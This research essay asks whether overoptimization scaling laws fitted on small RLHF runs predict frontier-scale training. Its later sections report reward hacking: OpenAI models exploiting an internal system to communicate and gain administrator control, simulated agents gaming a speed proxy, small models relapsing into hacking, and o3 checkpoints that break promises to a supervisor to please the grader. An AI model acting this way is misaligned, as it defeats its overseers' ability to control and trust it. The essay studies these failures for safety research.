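# Experiments that would test overoptimization scaling laws at frontier scale

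## What the overoptimization curves predict about a larger run

Late in training, developers reward a language model for good answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and paying people to judge every answer in a training run would cost too much. So developers collect a limited set of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. Training optimizes the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, rather than the gold reward, which is the measure that researchers treat as the truth about quality.

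The proxy and gold rewards usually rise together at first. With more training, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

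Something similar happened in New Zealand's public hospitals after July 2009, when the government required them to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues (2017), in *New Zealand’s emergency department target*, followed four hospitals and compared the reported length of stay with a total that also counted time in short-stay units, where hospitals keep patients for further observation. Reported stays kept falling through 2012, but total stays fell only from 2008 to 2010 and then stalled, largely because hospitals made more use of the short-stay units. In the same hospitals, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, found staff recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. The real improvements came in the first 18 months, before the gaming intensified.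 Here reported stay is the proxy and total stay is the gold measure, though the gold measure stopped improving rather than getting worse.

Pursuing the target helped at first, so a hospital manager or an AI developer needs to know how hard they can pursue it before it stops helping.

### Measuring how far a run has pushed

The policy is the language model that developers train or select answers from. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the weights.

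Researchers measure the amount of optimization with the KL divergence (KL), which describes how far the new policy has moved from the old one it started from. The KL, in nats, is the average of ln(p/q) over answers sampled from the new policy, where p and q are an answer's probabilities under the new and old policies. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* shows that if the new policy is equivalent to redrawing from the old one until an answer lands in a chosen subset, the KL is minus the natural logarithm of that subset's probability under the old policy. Restricting a model to the best 1% of its answers therefore gives a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

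For best-of-n the usual formula needs nothing but n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the old policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived by ranking the old policy's answers by proxy reward. An ordinary draw lands at a uniformly random percentile u (from 0 to 1), while the percentile of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u over the best draw, for which log u averages −1/n. Ten samples give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000. Because best-of-n needs so many samples to move far from the old policy, developers who want more optimization use reinforcement learning.

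Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL, not its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Its true KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of text but not for one-word answers. Applying a best-of-n curve from long answers to short ones can therefore overstate the KL on the horizontal axis.

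### The experiment behind the curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the rise and fall of gold reward in enough detail to fit curves to it. Doing this with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so they used a gold reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters and was built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, always labeling the answer that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

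Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters, but they added one with 6 billion to compare sizes. They optimized each policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so gains are measured in standard deviations.

Write d for the square root of the KL. (Some papers use d for the KL itself.) The gold reward R then followed two simple forms:

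Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast gold reward climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers that drift away from the reward model's training data, where its scores are less meaningful. They found the functional forms by trial rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the start of a run. A variant with log(1 + d) fixes this but extrapolated substantially worse.

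### Where the curves peak

Gold reward peaks at the distance d where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). (One figure caption in the paper labels this quantity the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. At that distance, α − β log d equals β, so the gold reward is βd.

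| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β, twice the peak distance | exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance |

A small-run fit is a curve whose form and coefficients come from smaller runs than the one it is meant to predict. Such a fit will get the ratio α/β at least slightly wrong. In the best-of-n form, a ratio that is 10% too high makes the predicted peak distance 10% too large. In the reinforcement learning form, the ratio is in an exponent, so the same error has a larger effect. If the true ratio were 4 and the fit gave 4.4, the predicted peak distance would be about 1.5 times too large and the predicted KL at the peak about 2.2 times too large.

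Errors in that direction also lose more of the available gain. Under the reinforcement learning form, a run that stops at half the peak distance has 85% of that gain, while a run that continues to twice the peak distance has 61%.

### What "larger" can mean

A curve fitted to small runs transfers if it predicts a larger run's results within an error margin set in advance. But a run can be larger in several ways, and success in one is only weak evidence that the curve will transfer in the others.

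The simplest extrapolation keeps the same policy and reward model and optimizes to a higher KL. It succeeds if coefficients fitted at low KL correctly predict the gold reward at high KL. Gao and colleagues checked this for best-of-n by fixing the functional form on data up to 1,000 samples and then extending the data to 60,000.

Developers, though, budget in steps and GPU-hours, not nats. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to steps. If that continued, a run ten times as long would reach ten times the d. The relationship between steps and KL depends on the recipe (the initial policy, reward, data order, algorithm and hyperparameters). In their setting, for example, a KL penalty slowed the growth of KL but didn't measurably change the gold reward at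 a given KL, so it worked like early stopping. Extrapolating to a longer run therefore requires accurate predictions of both KL from steps and gold reward from KL.

Run length has also increased quickly at the frontier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite a more than tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, and found that the rest of the run followed it closely. The fit did extrapolate, but it predicted the pass rate on held-out mathematics problems, which measures the trained task on new prompts, and there was no separate gold reward. The fitted curve is also an S-shape that levels off, so it cannot turn down even if aspects of quality that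 the pass rate doesn't measure get worse.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. If that held generally, a developer could find the peak KL on a small policy and use it for a large one, but two sizes a factor of five apart are weak evidence that it does.

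The evidence covers a thousandfold range of reward model sizes. Over that range, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the curves could be fit with a constant α and only β falling as reward models grew. A lower β moves the peak further out and makes it higher. Transfer to a larger reward model means extrapolating the trend in the coefficients and predicting the peak before anyone optimizes against that model.

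Preference data gave Gao and colleagues no comparably clean law. More comparisons helped, and below about 2,000 the reward models hardly beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the problem with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Writing M for the number of comparisons, they found that peak gold reward grew like the square root of log M. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

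σ √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold rewards and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, extra KL buys nothing, and the KL worth spending grows only with log M: going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would justify about 4.6 more nats. A data law transfers if peaks measured with thousands of comparisons predict the peak with millions. Aouad and colleagues tested theirs with best-of-n and with an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, and leave actual policy training to future work.

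Training at frontier scale, meaning the scale of the leading labs' own runs, goes beyond the experiments used to fit the curves in several ways at once, including model size, reinforcement learning compute and run length. A fit that holds when each of these increases separately could still be wrong when they all increase together.

### Inside and outside the fitted range

A scaling law's close fit to existing runs is weak evidence that it will extrapolate beyond them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two laws to reinforcement learning runs up to step 200, one that rises indefinitely with the logarithm of compute and one that levels off toward a plateau. The two curves were nearly identical over that range. When the runs continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the first law overpredicted by a growing margin. Even then, the forecasts were reliable only on mathematics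 benchmarks, the domain of training, and brittle on coding and planning.

The data law has the same weakness. For the smallest proxy that Aouad and colleagues trained, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a hundred times more data, the two forms would predict meaningfully different peaks.

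Overoptimization curves are even harder to extrapolate because the peak comes late. Under the best-of-n form, a run that stops at a quarter of the peak distance has a gold reward only one eighth below the straight line αd. Fitting β to that run means locating the peak from this small deviation, which noise can hide.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) treats predictive power as the main value of a scaling law and checks its own laws at one or two orders of magnitude more training compute. That is a sensible standard for testing overoptimization laws too, and a doubling falls well short of it. The cleanest test would be a preregistered prediction, which researchers fix and time-stamp before the run. They would predict the KL and gold reward at the peak, with margins of error, and specify whether the gold reward comes from a model, a rule-based checker or people.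 They could then score checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at different points in the run, to see where the peak fell.

Nobody has shown in public that a small-run fit passes such a test at frontier scale, and researchers disagree about whether one would. The coefficients varied smoothly across a thousandfold range of reward model sizes, which is some evidence that it would. But a stronger policy in a longer run may find exploits, ways of earning proxy reward without the quality it stands for, that appeared in no small run and that no smooth curve can predict. Other researchers would forecast the exploits themselves. *SimHack* (2026) predicts, before a run begins, the onset of hacking under a given recipe, meaning the training step at which a given exploit passes a stated frequency. It does not predict the height or position of a peak.

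## The case that fits from small runs will hold at frontier scale

If fits from small runs transfer, researchers can predict overoptimization in a frontier run by extending the curves they already have. The case for this is that the trends have been smooth so far. Gold reward has risen and fallen in a similar way under several training methods, the curves' coefficients have changed gradually as reward models grew, and in a few experiments a curve fitted to the early or small-scale data matched the rest.

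### A prediction made before the data

Gao and colleagues had already chosen a functional form when they extended their best-of-n data from 1,000 samples per prompt to 60,000, and the gold model's scores stayed close to the form's predictions. Researchers who try enough curves will find one that fits the data they already have, so a form that also fits data collected later deserves more trust.

The extrapolation was shorter than it sounds, though, because sixty times the samples raised d by a factor of only about 1.3, from 2.43 to 3.16. If gold reward had peaked at exactly 1,000 samples, the form would predict a loss of 9% of the gain by 60,000 samples, so most of the fall would still lie outside the data. Doubling d from 2.43 would have taken about 50 billion samples per prompt.

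A supporter of transfer can use the same arithmetic to argue that a frontier developer who uses best-of-n will never get far outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested, because even huge increases in effort are small steps along the curve. This is a good argument for transfer with best-of-n, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

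The test for reinforcement learning was also weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of their runs and compared the extrapolated curves with the rest. But they had chosen the functional form after seeing the full runs, so the comparison tested only the coefficients.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

Because the coefficients change smoothly with reward model size, a developer could forecast the peak gold score for a large reward model before optimizing against it. They would train several small reward models, fit α and β for each, extrapolate the trend to the large one, and calculate the peak from the extrapolated values. Gao and colleagues did the last step for best-of-n, using the fitted form to predict the peak gold score for each reward model size.

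Gao and colleagues link β to unfamiliar answers, so they interpret its steady fall as a sign that reward models become steadily more robust as they get larger. The results showed no sign of a sudden change between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two even smaller reward models, but these scored near chance and did not follow the trend, and they were left out of the fits.

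Gao and colleagues found that their two policies, which differed in size, peaked at almost the same KL. They had more or less expected the larger one to peak at a lower KL, because a more capable policy could find the reward model's flaws sooner. The result was similar when they replaced the 12-million-parameter reward model with one of 3 billion. The larger policy also moved less far in KL over the same number of steps, which suggests that a developer who enlarges only the policy would reach the peak later in training.

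More recent work supports the trend in reward model size, but only for one type of reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that compare two answers and write a verdict instead of producing a score. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold model, then used each judge to train policies that write stories. Among judges that gave their verdict immediately, larger ones produced policies that the gold model rated higher, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

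Judges that wrote out their reasoning before deciding agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of story pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, they produced policies with a lower peak rating, and their results improved less regularly with size. In one run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise wins) and fell to 501 by step 460. A trend fitted to one kind of judge would have predicted the other poorly, even though both came from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

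### Splitting a long run into short ones

Developers can also avoid long extrapolations by training in stages. At each stage, they collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning form implies if α and β stay the same from stage to stage and the distances add up. With k stages and a total distance d, each stage covers d/k, so the total gold reward is

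R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high as in a single stage. More importantly for transfer, no single stage has to go beyond the distances that small runs cover, so a frontier run becomes a series of small ones.

The assumption that the coefficients stay constant is doubtful. A policy entering its fifth stage already has a higher gold reward, so it would probably gain less from further optimization, as the larger of the two policies did. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the stages became very short, but left testing this to future work.

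### The same shape under other training methods

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers that people have compared, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. The change in an answer's log-probability serves as an implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions.

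They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a policy near its starting point. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under the weakest constraint, policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

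Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning form fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The fit is somewhat surprising because these methods use neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. But Rafailov and colleagues fitted the form to runs they had already made. They did not use small policies to predict a large one, and they lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters.

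Policy size also had a clear effect here. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly moved the peak, but the two findings are probably compatible. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges both, and larger reward models do push the peak further out.

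The gold score also rises and then falls with rubric rewards, where a model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score came from HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark of difficult health questions that a model grades against physicians' criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. So the problem that Gao and colleagues' curves describe still occurs with newer rewards than the reward models of 2022. Data like these could show whether their functional form would have predicted the peak around step 240 from the first hundred steps.

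### A reason for gains to slow down

A curve is easier to trust outside its fitted range when there is a reason for its shape. Gao and colleagues found their curve by trial, but Aouad and colleagues used a simple model of the problem to derive a limit on the gain in gold reward. For a KL budget of K nats, the limit is σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In the model, each answer in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy must then pick a relevant answer. The starting policy has no information about the rewards, so its average gold reward is μ.

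The KL part of the limit reflects how rare very good answers are. If scores are normally distributed, the probability that an answer scores at least z standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−z²/2). Restricting the policy to those answers requires a KL divergence of about z²/2 nats, so K nats allow a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. For example, two nats allow a gain of 2σ, and eight allow 4σ.

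The proof makes this exact. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Because the rewards are normal, the average of e^f under the old policy is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This limit holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right side equals σ√(2K).

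The data part of the limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The comparisons give the policy no information about any other answer, so those are worth only μ on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even if training revealed their exact gold rewards, the policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Setting m = 1 + 2pM gives the limit, where the extra 1 allows for falling back on an average answer.

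For example, if one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, then 300,000 comparisons of two answers each include about 600 relevant answers. Since log 601 is 6.4, a KL above 6.4 nats cannot raise the limit further. Mislabeled comparisons don't raise it either, since they give the policy no extra information.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get close to the limit. If the comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, they reveal the full ranking of those answers, and the policy can pick the highest-ranked one that is relevant. With large budgets, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit, so the slow growth is a feature of the model rather than the result of a loose bound.

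This gives supporters of transfer a reason to expect the same slow growth at larger scales. But once K exceeds the data term, the limit stays flat, whereas in overoptimization gold reward falls. A developer can use the theory to find when extra KL stops being useful, but not how much damage it does.

### What the data experiment held out

To test the data part, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and had their gold model label the 300 pairs for each prompt. For each setting, they trained ten proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n for many values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

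A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, for all three sizes of proxy. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the line still explained about 95% to 96%. The law also held when the theory's assumptions were violated. On the four prompts they examined closely, the gold rewards were visibly not normal, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

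However, the percentages measure only fit, because each line was fitted to all ten proxies and the experiment held out no range of M to test predictions. The 128 evaluation prompts were new, but they test whether the gains carry over to other prompts, not whether the law extends to more data. The fits also use only the peak gold reward for each proxy, and the analysis doesn't measure any decline after it, so the results are evidence only about the height of the peak.

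Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. A developer who instead collected more comparisons for the same prompts might see a different trend.

If the law is right, predicting the effect of much more data requires only a moderate extrapolation on the √log M scale. The experiment ran from 2.53 to 3.55 on that scale, and a hundredfold increase in data, to 30 million comparisons, would reach 4.15, extending the tested range by a little under 60%. The law is therefore a good candidate for testing, since a team could fit it on 300,000 comparisons and predict the peak for a few million.

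### Predicting reward from compute

The longest public extrapolation in reinforcement learning for language models comes from Khatri and colleagues, who developed a training recipe called ScaleRL. They modeled the pass rate R after an amount of compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. An automated checker measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems every 100 steps. The fit excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rose too quickly to follow the curve.

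For the 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65 over 100,000 hours. The difference is well within the 0.02 error margin suggested by three repeats of a shorter run. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Khatri and colleagues also trained a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the run up to 45,000.

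Khatri and colleagues fitted the larger model's curve to its own early training, not to the 8-billion-parameter run. They showed at two model sizes that the start of a long run can predict the rest, but not that a small model's run can predict a large model's.

They also built ScaleRL from components that stayed stable for longer than their initial recipe, which broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. This is a reasonable way to make training predictable, and leading labs have good reason to do the same, but it means the result applies to stable recipes and not to reinforcement learning in general.

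ScaleRL has no separate gold reward, though, so it shows only that the growth of a reward can be predictable, not that the gap between proxy and gold reward can be. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs, which used small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept improving while scores on separate benchmarks stalled. A curve fitted to the pass rate would not have shown the stall. Similarly, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same mathematics problems both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

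ScaleRL still helps the case for transfer, because it shows that long reinforcement learning runs can be forecast when the recipe is stable. If they were too erratic to forecast at all, there would be little point in forecasting the gold reward.

### From small models to large ones

Predicting one model's results from another's is harder, but there is some progress. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because it takes little enough compute to repeat the whole training process many times. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles at several of those sizes, rewarding moves that matched the known solution. A model's loss at the end of pretraining (its error at predicting the next token of human games) predicted how well it would solve puzzles after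 a given amount of reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern in mathematics, using checkpoints of one language model with different amounts of pretraining.

Shen and colleagues also found that the ceiling in ScaleRL's curve is hard to estimate until a run is long enough to start leveling off. Most of their runs were too short, so they instead fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which describes the next stretch of a run but can't be used to estimate its ceiling.

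The widest tested range comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch in Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game. They fitted a line to runs that used between 10^15 and 10^17 arithmetic operations, then compared it with runs at 10^18 and 10^19. They measured performance in Elo ratings instead of raw game scores. Every agent played the same levels, and for each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level counted as the winner.

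With ten times the compute, the predicted ratings were off by about 6 percentage points of win rate, too high in Starpilot and too low in Craftax. With a hundred times the compute, they were about 11 points too high in both games. The agents did about as well as the line predicted for a little under half the compute they used. Part of that shortfall may come from the settings, since at the largest scale the researchers trained only the configuration their scaling laws recommended. Forecasts this accurate are useful for planning, and the errors indicate how well fits from small runs could realistically hold when compute grows a hundredfold.

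Raw scores extrapolated much worse than Elo, and in Craftax a line in raw score didn't even fit the small runs well. Similarly, a curve that fails to transfer when researchers measure gold reward in standard deviations might still transfer when they measure it as a win rate, so a failed prediction on one scale wouldn't rule out extrapolating from small runs.

The smooth trend in Craftax also had a local reversal between 10^14 and 10^15 operations, where a larger network fell behind a smaller one and then overtook it again. The researchers think this happened because agents stopped fighting enemies as they learned to reach the dungeon, which gave more reward. The fitted line still predicted the later ratings reasonably well, although the researchers doubt that one scaling law can cover every environment. As with ScaleRL, the agents trained on the same score that determined their ratings, so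 there was no proxy to overoptimize.

Someone who believes in transfer could combine these results into a single forecast, using the early part of a large run to predict proxy reward from compute, as Khatri and colleagues did, and small runs to learn how gold reward depends on proxy reward. Gao and colleagues offer some support for this. In their experiments, the relationship between proxy and gold reward looked similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, even though the two methods used very different amounts of KL. But they could not find a satisfactory curve for proxy reward, and their attempts underestimated it at high KL. Khatri and colleagues had an easier quantity to predict, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, while a reward model's score has no upper limit.

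## The case that small-run fits will fail at frontier scale

Gao and colleagues, who introduced the curves, gave some of the best reasons to doubt that small-run fits will transfer. They thought their results might break down once policies became capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and advised "caution when using these results for extrapolation." Experiments on simulated agents and on a frontier training run make that warning more concrete, although nobody has publicly shown a frontier run departing from a small-run fit.

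### What the original experiments left out

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted their two coefficients using a classification of the ways this can happen.

The mildest way is through noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an unrelated random error. Choosing answers with high proxy rewards then partly means choosing lucky errors. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward times

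Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

When the noise and the gold reward have equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is, on average, a gain in gold reward. This kind of noise lowers α, so gold reward rises more slowly, but it can't make gold reward fall. Gold reward falls mostly because optimization reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which β reflects. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

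Neither coefficient accounts for a policy that manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to do this, and they suspected that manipulation might come with sudden changes that break the trends.

Frontier models are now capable enough to find and exploit flaws in the software they can access during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026. It patched the flaws and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Nobody has published a gold-reward curve for that training, so the episode is evidence of what the models can do, but not of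 where their gold reward peaks.

Gao and colleagues also point out that a well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially while adding little KL. Suppose a policy uses some exploit in one answer out of a thousand. Training it to use the exploit every time, while changing nothing else, adds only ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Gold reward could therefore drop steeply over a small increase in KL, whereas both fitted forms bend gradually.

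The evidence on policy size was also thin, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, because they compared only two sizes. Raychev and colleagues have since trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against the same judge. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy had the highest and earliest peak, near step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded run. A developer who had watched only the small policies would have expected a much later peak. But the largest policy may have peaked in fewer steps because it covered more KL per step, although the larger policy covered less per step in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

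Other results point the opposite way. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of hacking fell as models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, though it was still 11.9% in the best case. Rogero's review of benchmarks finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, but a clear trend toward more sophisticated cheating. If hacking becomes rarer with size, a fit from small policies would overestimate hacking in larger ones, which is less harmful than underestimating it.

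The last warning concerns the gold reward model. Gao and colleagues worried that reward models might resemble each other too closely for one to stand in for people. If the proxy and the gold model share a flaw, answers that exploit it raise both scores, and the measured peak comes later than the true one. (Human raters make mistakes of their own.)

### Sudden changes in simulated agents

Gao and colleagues had a recent precedent for the sudden changes they mentioned. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a gold reward calculated directly from the simulation. Then they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

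For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less gold reward. In four of those five cases the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. One involved a car merging onto a highway. The gold reward penalized long commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed highway traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered the merging ones, but it made the stranded passengers' commutes much longer.

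A curve fitted to the smaller networks would have missed this, because none of them stopped the car. Checking the proxy against the gold reward might have given some warning here, because the two were negatively correlated. But in the other environments that Pan and colleagues checked, the correlation was positive even for fully trained agents, and some of those environments still had hacking. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends alone is not enough to keep a system safe.

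These agents were far simpler than language models, and they optimized hand-written formulas instead of a learned reward model. The thresholds also appeared as networks grew, not as one policy moved further in KL. So the experiments show that smooth trends in gold reward can end abruptly, but a developer can't use them to estimate how likely that is in a frontier run.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), small language models also changed behavior during a run, going from hacking to solving tasks legitimately, and sometimes back to hacking. Whether they relapsed depended on how much reward they could earn legitimately. Given easier tasks, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them legitimately, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, still relapsed. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models relapse sooner. Switching to harder tasks partway through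 a run could also cause a relapse, and a curve with a single peak would probably fit such a run poorly.

### Evidence from OpenAI's o3

The closest public evidence from a frontier run is about what the policy responds to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

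Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether the policy was learning to do what its developers intended or what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. Ordinary tests can't tell which it learned, because the two kinds of policy behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. So they changed what the policy believed about the grader.

They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set described the reverse. They then fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each set, gave both copies the same task and measured the difference in behavior. The documents described what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Reversing both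 preferences mattered because, if only the grader's had changed, a policy might have followed it because it assumed everyone else wanted the same thing.

In the main honesty test, the policy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on an early and a late checkpoint, with about 300 samples per copy. The table gives the share of runs in which the policy broke its promise.

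| Checkpoint | Copy trained to believe the grader rewards task completion | Copy trained to believe the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the 87% copy. Nearly all of the difference between its two copies therefore comes from the other one, which almost stopped breaking promises once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret, since both of its copies broke far fewer promises than the original, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient.

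The pattern recurred in a second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports. It also appeared across all four checkpoints in neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the policy increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was weak or uncertain on some evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied a single run with mostly short tasks.

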